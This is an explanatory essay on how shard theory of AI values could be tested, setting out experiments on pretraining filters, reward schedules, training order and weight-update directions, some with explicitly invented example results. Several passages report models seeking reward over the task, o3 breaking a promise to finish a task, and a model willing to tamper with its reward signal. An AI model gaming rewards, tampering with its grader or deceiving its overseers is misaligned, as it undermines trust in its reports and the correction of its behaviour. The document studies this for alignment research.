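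Miller also cites brain scans showing that genes influence connections throughout the cortex, as evidence against shard theory's assumption that the cortex starts out locally random. The conflict is less direct than Miller suggests, because shard theory allows genes to set the cortex's large-scale layout, which is mostly what the scans show. They can't show whether a newborn has a specific circuit for fairness or religion.

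In the discussion that followed, a commenter defended the theory by arguing that hardly anyone wants an electrode in the brain's reward centres, which resembles Udell's argument about heroin. Miller answered that people find plenty of other ways to exploit their reward systems, from video games to fentanyl, and that a theory of human values has to explain both the attraction and the resistance. Shard theory outlines an explanation, since a person may form a shard for fentanyl after trying it but won't from only reading about it. It doesn't predict who will try the drug or explain why only some users become addicted.

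Better data on people would help, but the decisive experiment would mean assigning a thousand babies to different childhoods, which nobody can do. Brown and Young could give 108 agents different histories of reward and know exactly what each one had received. Twin and adoption studies can separate the effects of genes from those of a home, but they don't record the rewards each child received there.

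## Which experiments would test shard theory more directly?

Researchers could test shard theory more directly in at least five ways. Some of these designs build on published proposals, and others are hypothetical.

| Experiment | Origin of the design | What researchers have already done |
|---|---|---|
| Same rewards for random and pretrained agents | Hypothetical | Reinforcement from different starting points |
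| Pretraining without text about reward | Extends a condition in one of Turner's forecasts | Pretraining without most text about AI, but no reinforcement |
| Reinforcement during pretraining | Hypothetical | Preference scores in pretraining, and reinforcement of half-trained models |
| Same rewards in different orders | Hypothetical | Training methods in different orders |
| Shards as directions in weight updates | Jacob Drori's proposal, with a hypothetical removal test | A similar search in supervised fine-tuning |

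### Random and pretrained agents with the same rewards

Researchers could test whether a language model can stand in for a learner that starts blank by training both in the same text-based game. On each turn, the agent would read a short description of a room and choose a command such as "take apple". Half of the agents would start with random weights, and the other half would be copies of the same network pretrained on ordinary text.

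Each agent trains on one of three reward schedules. The kitchen schedule rewards taking apples in the kitchen and books in the garden. The garden schedule swaps the two rooms, and the mixed schedule rewards both objects equally often in both rooms. With 20 random seeds for each combination, the experiment needs 2 × 3 × 20 = 120 training runs.

After training, the researchers put each agent in new rooms that share some furniture with the kitchen or the garden, and place an apple and a book equally close to the agent. The context gap is how much more often the agent takes the apple in kitchen-like rooms than in garden-like ones. Shard theory predicts a positive gap after the kitchen schedule and a negative gap after the garden schedule. An agent that had learned to value only one kind of object would have a gap near zero. According to the selection account, the schedule should affect a pretrained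 agent less, because its pretraining text already associates apples with kitchens.

These invented results contain an interaction, which means that the effect of the schedule depends on the starting point:

| Start | Gap after kitchen schedule | After mixed schedule | After garden schedule | Effect of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +40 points | 0 | −40 | 80 |
| Pretrained | +40 points | +25 | +10 | 30 |

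The interaction here is 80 − 30 = 50 points. If a real experiment gave this result, language models would be a poor guide to how rewards shape a blank learner. If the schedule moved both groups by 80 points, a language model would be a good substitute for a blank learner, at least for testing the claim that values follow the contexts of reward. If it moved neither group, that would be evidence against the claim for both.

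The researchers should also check the interaction in log-odds, the logistic scale used in earlier examples. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same size as a rise from 90% to 96%. An interaction in percentage points can therefore appear just because one group was already close to 100%.

The main obstacle is that a randomly initialized network needs far more attempts to learn the game. If both groups get the same number of attempts, the randomly initialized agents will be worse at the game. If both groups instead train to the same skill, those agents will have received more rewards. The researchers would have to make both comparisons.

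Researchers could also test starting points between the two. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* describes a model with one billion weights that a Harvard team pretrained from scratch, saving copies along the way. Reinforcement learning on a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised its score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early copies failed to improve. Training a series of copies like these in the apple game could show how much pretraining it takes before the schedule loses its influence.

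*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) comes close to this design. The researchers applied identical reinforcement learning to models that differed only in their earlier training, on tasks that included a simulated shop and a text-based household. In the household, the performance gap between the models grew during reinforcement learning. On the other tasks it sometimes narrowed but never reversed. The starting point had a lasting effect on skill, but the study did not measure the models' preferences, and none of the models started untrained.

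Twenty seeds are justified because results from reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning. The measured effect ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across the three accuracy runs, while the averages for the two rewards differed by only 0.056. If that much variation is typical, researchers would need about 23 runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about twice as many runs in each group, so 120 runs would be enough to detect only a fairly large interaction.

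### Pretraining without text about reward

A language model might seek reward because reinforcement taught it to, or because its pretraining text describes AI systems as doing so. To separate these causes, researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with everything about rewards, graders and AI training removed. They would then put both models through the same reinforcement learning, including some tasks with flawed checks, and measure how often each model chose reward over the task before and after this training.

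Suppose the ordinary model seeks reward 10% of the time before reinforcement and 50% afterwards. If the filtered model goes from 2% to 45%, reinforcement can produce reward-seeking largely without the text that was filtered out. If it goes from 2% to only 5%, most of the ordinary model's increase depended on that text.

Turner's original argument about blank learners predicts the smaller rise, while Chan's selection argument predicts the larger one, because a capable model might work out from experience that something is grading it.

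A small rise would still have two possible explanations, because the filter removes both the concept of reward and the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI. A third corpus could distinguish between these explanations by keeping neutral descriptions of training but leaving out stories about AI systems that seek reward.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the pretraining half of this experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, and filtered the data for one model with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of it. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems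 to the unfiltered text reduced the rate to 9%.

Some of these differences survived supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. But a model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better after it, so a base model's tendencies don't reliably predict those of the finished model. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, trained each version only once, and tested for misaligned choices in general, so their results don't show whether filtering would prevent reward-seeking.

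The largest obstacle is computing time. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Ten runs for each of two corpora would take 400,000 hours before any reinforcement began. Repeating only the reinforcement stage would take less, but it couldn't show how much the results depended on chance differences between pretraining runs.

The filter will also be imperfect, because a model that has read about school exams and sales bonuses can probably work out what a grader is. Measurement could undo the filtering too, since the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues use, about 20 million tokens for each copy, would teach the model exactly what the researchers had removed. The researchers would need to rely instead on the choices the model makes within its tasks.

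### Turner's two forecasts

Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer has detailed resolution criteria. It fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained by reinforcement that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice, it takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
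- The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning. It doesn't count if developers told the system to maximize reward or fine-tuned it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

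The second forecast is about the cause. It resolves yes only if the first does and at least one further condition holds:

- Researchers replicate the result in a model that never saw text about AI, including descriptions of reinforcement learning, reward hacking and alignment.
- The behaviour persists after researchers remove stereotypes of badly behaved AI, using a method that credible earlier work has shown to be reliable.
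- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour came from reinforcement alone, and not from the model imitating what a misaligned AI would do.

In all other cases, both questions resolve no.

The closest evidence on the first condition is Højmark and colleagues' test of whether o3 keeps a promise that stops it from finishing its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which graders reward finishing the task. It broke the promise 9% of the time after training on documents in which graders reward honesty and OpenAI's leaders want the task done. The late version therefore usually gave up the task when it had been trained on documents in which giving up would score better. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

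That is a preference for the grader's verdict over completing the task, but it appeared in only one scenario, and the documents also made honesty more salient in general. The model also did not tamper with its reward signal. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper, but it was trained in deliberately exploitable environments, which may not count as standard training.

If the first forecast resolves yes, that would refute Turner's prediction but not shard theory, because a dominant reward shard would fit the theory's mechanism. It would, however, count against Chan's thesis that the reward function is a poor guide to an agent's goals.

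A negative result would be weaker evidence, because several theories predict it. On the selection account, the model may have kept a well-behaved character from pretraining. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* expected a model to want control of its reward signal only if it came across an opportunity to take control during training, which would be hard in a commercial system.

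The 70% threshold makes a "no" resolution even less informative about shards. Suppose a model always chooses reward over the task in programming, never does so elsewhere, and half the test tasks involve programming. It scores 50%, so the forecast resolves "no", even though a strong shard for reward that is active only in programming is the kind of value shard theory describes. The forecasts test a claim about reward optimizers well, but they hardly test whether values consist of shards.

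### Reinforcement during pretraining

To test whether concepts and values develop together, researchers could mix reinforcement into pretraining. They might reward models for writing short stories in which a child shares her food. One group of models would receive these rewards throughout pretraining, and another would receive the same number afterwards.

The researchers would then reward both groups for stories in which the child keeps the food, and measure how long the old preference lasts. They would also offer each model a choice between a story about sharing and a higher score. If the juice story is right that order matters, early rewards should produce a preference for sharing that lasts longer and depends less on the score. If the selection account is right, timing should matter less, because both groups are trained on the same text and can write as the same characters. Later rewards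 could also have a stronger effect simply because they are more recent, so both groups should finish with the same block of text and no rewards.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried something similar in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining, on three tasks. In the best of them, conditional training, a reward model scores the training text, and a marker before each passage indicates whether the score was good or bad. Users later put the good marker in the prompt. These models satisfied the preferences much better than models pretrained the ordinary way and then fine-tuned with feedback.

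This supports the idea that timing matters, but it isn't the kind of reinforcement shard theory describes. Each update is an ordinary pretraining update, so the model learns to write the bad passages as well as the good ones. The score is added to the context and doesn't strengthen or weaken actions the model has tried. The baby in shard theory's juice example has no such marker to indicate which of her habits to use.

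The comparison may also involve different amounts of feedback, because a model scored throughout pretraining receives more scores. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes feedback throughout pretraining as critical to the method, but says there is little research on the effects of model size, the amount of feedback and the complexity of the preferences. The scoring need not take much compute, since the reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps to train, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

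More recent work uses actual reinforcement. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) extended reinforcement learning to the kind of text that models normally only learn to predict. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, from a Harvard team, averaged an imitation update and a reinforcement update within each training step. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, this method produced the highest share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

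The Harvard results also complicate the view that reinforcement only sharpens existing abilities. When the team applied reinforcement directly to a half-trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. So the effect of reward on an ability depends on the kind of training that came before. The team measured only abilities, so these results don't show whether values behave the same way.

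The main obstacle is that a model early in pretraining can do almost nothing worth rewarding. Its first stories will be gibberish, so the reward would have to start with something as simple as naming a food and become more demanding as the model learned. The stories should also influence what the model reads next. For example, the experimenters could add text that describes what happens after the child shares. Otherwise the experiment would leave out the baby's ability to affect her own experience.

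### Same rewards in different orders

Brown and Young found that training order strongly affected agents that learned simple mazes. Researchers could look for similar effects in language models by arranging one set of tasks and rewards in ten orders and training 20 copies of a model on each. The tasks might reward blunt answers in some settings and tactful ones in others. The researchers would then measure how blunt each of the 200 models was in settings that were not in its training.

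Researchers should run the experiment in two versions. In the replay version, every model learns from the same recorded answers and rewards, so only their order varies. In the live version, the models get the same tasks but write their own answers, so a model that has become blunt will produce more blunt answers for reward to strengthen. The difference between the two versions would show how much this feedback adds to the effect of order.

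The researchers should also separate the effect of order from that of chance. Suppose order produces a standard deviation of 6 points in bluntness, and random seeds produce one of 8 points. Variances add, so order accounts for

6² ÷ (6² + 8²) = 36%

of the variation. A developer could use that part to shape a model's values, but the other 64% would be luck. For shard theory's claims about path dependence and reliable steering to hold together, order should matter a lot and seeds only a little.

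The selection account predicts that order will matter little, because every copy starts with the same characters and gets the same evidence about which one to adopt. Shard theory and associative learning theory both predict that order will have an effect, so shard theorists would have to say beforehand which orders will produce the bluntest models.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, have come closest to this experiment. They trained three base models on survey answers typical of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. All the models began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through direct preference optimization followed by GRPO, and others went through GRPO first. GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question.

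Models trained with direct preference optimization and then GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in their training data less than models trained in the reverse order. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct preference optimization makes a model so confident that it keeps giving the same answer, so GRPO then has no differing answers to compare and changes the model little.

Earlier preferences were also hard to remove. Liu and colleagues gave copies of a Llama model different political leanings, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought them all close to neutral. Direct preference optimization on the same mixture left them near where they had started. When the training included GRPO, some copies could not reach neutrality with any mixture in the final stage. One would expect this if reward can't strengthen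 an answer that a model never produces.

Two models with similar views could also differ in how firmly they hold them. One group of models started neutral and became Republican in the final stage of training, while another was Republican throughout. In the two-stage runs, an intervention called "Override" changed 10% of answers in the first group and 2% in the second. A test that only records a model's current answers would miss this effect of its training history. But both groups include a range of Republican leanings, so the second may have held more extreme views before the intervention.

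These experiments varied the order of training methods and the mixture of opinions in successive stages, but none gave models the same rewards in a different order. An experiment that does this should end every run with the same block of tasks, because the most recent rewards may have the most influence regardless of what came before. If the models still differ after that block, recency is a less likely explanation.

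Experiments on small models could also overstate how much chance differences in training matter in large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different random seeds become more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones never do. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the order of the data seemed to cause slightly more variation than the initial weights, but runs that differed in either were broadly similar. Neither study is about values or reward.

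### Shards as directions in weight updates

Jacob Drori has proposed a way to identify shards, whereas the other experiments only test what shards are supposed to do. Pope and Turner define a shard as computations that are active in certain contexts and were strengthened by "similar" reinforcement events, but they don't specify what counts as a computation or as similar. Drori treats a computation as a direction in weight space, which is a pattern of changes across a model's weights. Two reinforcement events are similar if they push the weights in some of the same directions. Drori calls these choices somewhat arbitrary, but made them so that the definition could be implemented in code.

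The tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each of its inputs from a few items in a large dictionary. Here each input is an update from reinforcement learning. If Δθₜ is the change to the weights at step t, the autoencoder looks for directions d₁, d₂ and so on such that

Δθₜ ≈ Σⱼ aₜⱼ dⱼ

with most of the amounts aₜⱼ equal to zero. One update might consist of 0.8 of a direction for checking calculations and 0.3 of a direction for polite refusals. On Drori's definition, each direction in the dictionary is a shard.

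Size is one practical problem, because a dictionary of 1,000 directions for a model with eight billion weights would contain eight trillion numbers. Drori suggests using only some of the weights, describing the directions in a compressed low-rank form, and training the autoencoder during reinforcement so that only recent updates need to be stored. Each update also averages over attempts at many tasks, so recording each attempt's contribution separately would be better.

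Researchers also don't know whether a few directions can describe each update. Drori is somewhat hopeful because reinforcement learning has been found to leave most weights unchanged, but an update that changes few weights isn't necessarily a sum of a few recurring directions. Nor can researchers reliably recover the directions from the finished model, because some changes cancel out by the end of training. This happened to 8% of the weights in one model that Mukherjee and colleagues studied.

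After finding the directions, researchers would still need to test whether they are shards in Pope and Turner's sense, which they could do by removing one. If cⱼ is the sum of the amounts of direction dⱼ over all of training, subtracting cⱼdⱼ from the final weights removes approximately what reward added along that direction. If the direction is a shard, the model's behaviour should then change in contexts like those that produced it, and much less elsewhere. As a control, researchers could subtract a vector of the same size in a random direction.

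Suppose one direction comes mainly from rewards for blunt code reviews. Shard theory predicts that if we remove it, the share of code reviews that are blunt might fall from, say, 80% to 25%, while other conversations barely change. If reward had selected a blunt character, removing the direction should make the model more tactful everywhere. If the model pursued reward itself, we should find a direction that recurs in all kinds of tasks, and removing it should make the model less sensitive to its grader in each of them.

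Some dependence on context would be unsurprising under any theory, since even a rank-one update affects only inputs that match its pattern. A harder test would use situations that look different but have the same purpose, such as code reviews in another language. If the bluntness disappears there too, the direction is probably tied to the concept of a code review and not just to familiar wording.

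In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) tried a similar search on supervised fine-tuning. Rosser computed how each of 5,000 training examples would change a small Gemma model, and decomposed these changes into 500 directions. The clearest directions corresponded to types of task, such as simple arithmetic or correcting grammar. But only 43 of the 500 passed a fairly low threshold for consistency, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures.

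Moving the weights along some of these directions had large effects. One direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving the opposite way reduced it to zero. About 40 of the 100 test questions did not invite a list, so at least 34 or so of those must have received one when the share was 94%. That change in the weights spread the behaviour well beyond its natural context. The test that matters for shards is removing only the amount that training added, and these results don't show what that would do.

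Several studies suggest that a small number of directions matter most in reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the largest rank-one part of each update was enough to recover much of the trained model's reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined an adapter of rank up to 64 and found that its effect at the start of an answer was concentrated in a few directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared how the main directions develop in ordinary training and in training where the model learns to cheat.

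These studies use a decomposition that ranks perpendicular directions by size. One large direction could therefore combine several shards, and one shard could span several directions. A sparse dictionary might separate the shards better because it is designed to find patterns that recur in different updates.

A direction also captures only what reward changed. Much of the computation behind a language model's blunt review may come from pretraining, so removing the direction should restore the base model's behavior rather than eliminate bluntness altogether. Researchers would need another method to find which existing computations the direction strengthens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes one that breaks a model's weights into small components with identifiable roles, which researchers could then edit by hand.

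*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a language model that plays chess, proposes the simplest version of the removal test but does not run it. In one of the model's weight matrices, a single direction accounts for 89% of the squared size of the change from reinforcement. Researchers would remove such directions and see whether the model makes fewer legal moves, or add them to the model from before reinforcement and see whether it makes more. To test for shards, they would also have to check that the model's behaviour outside chess stayed the same.
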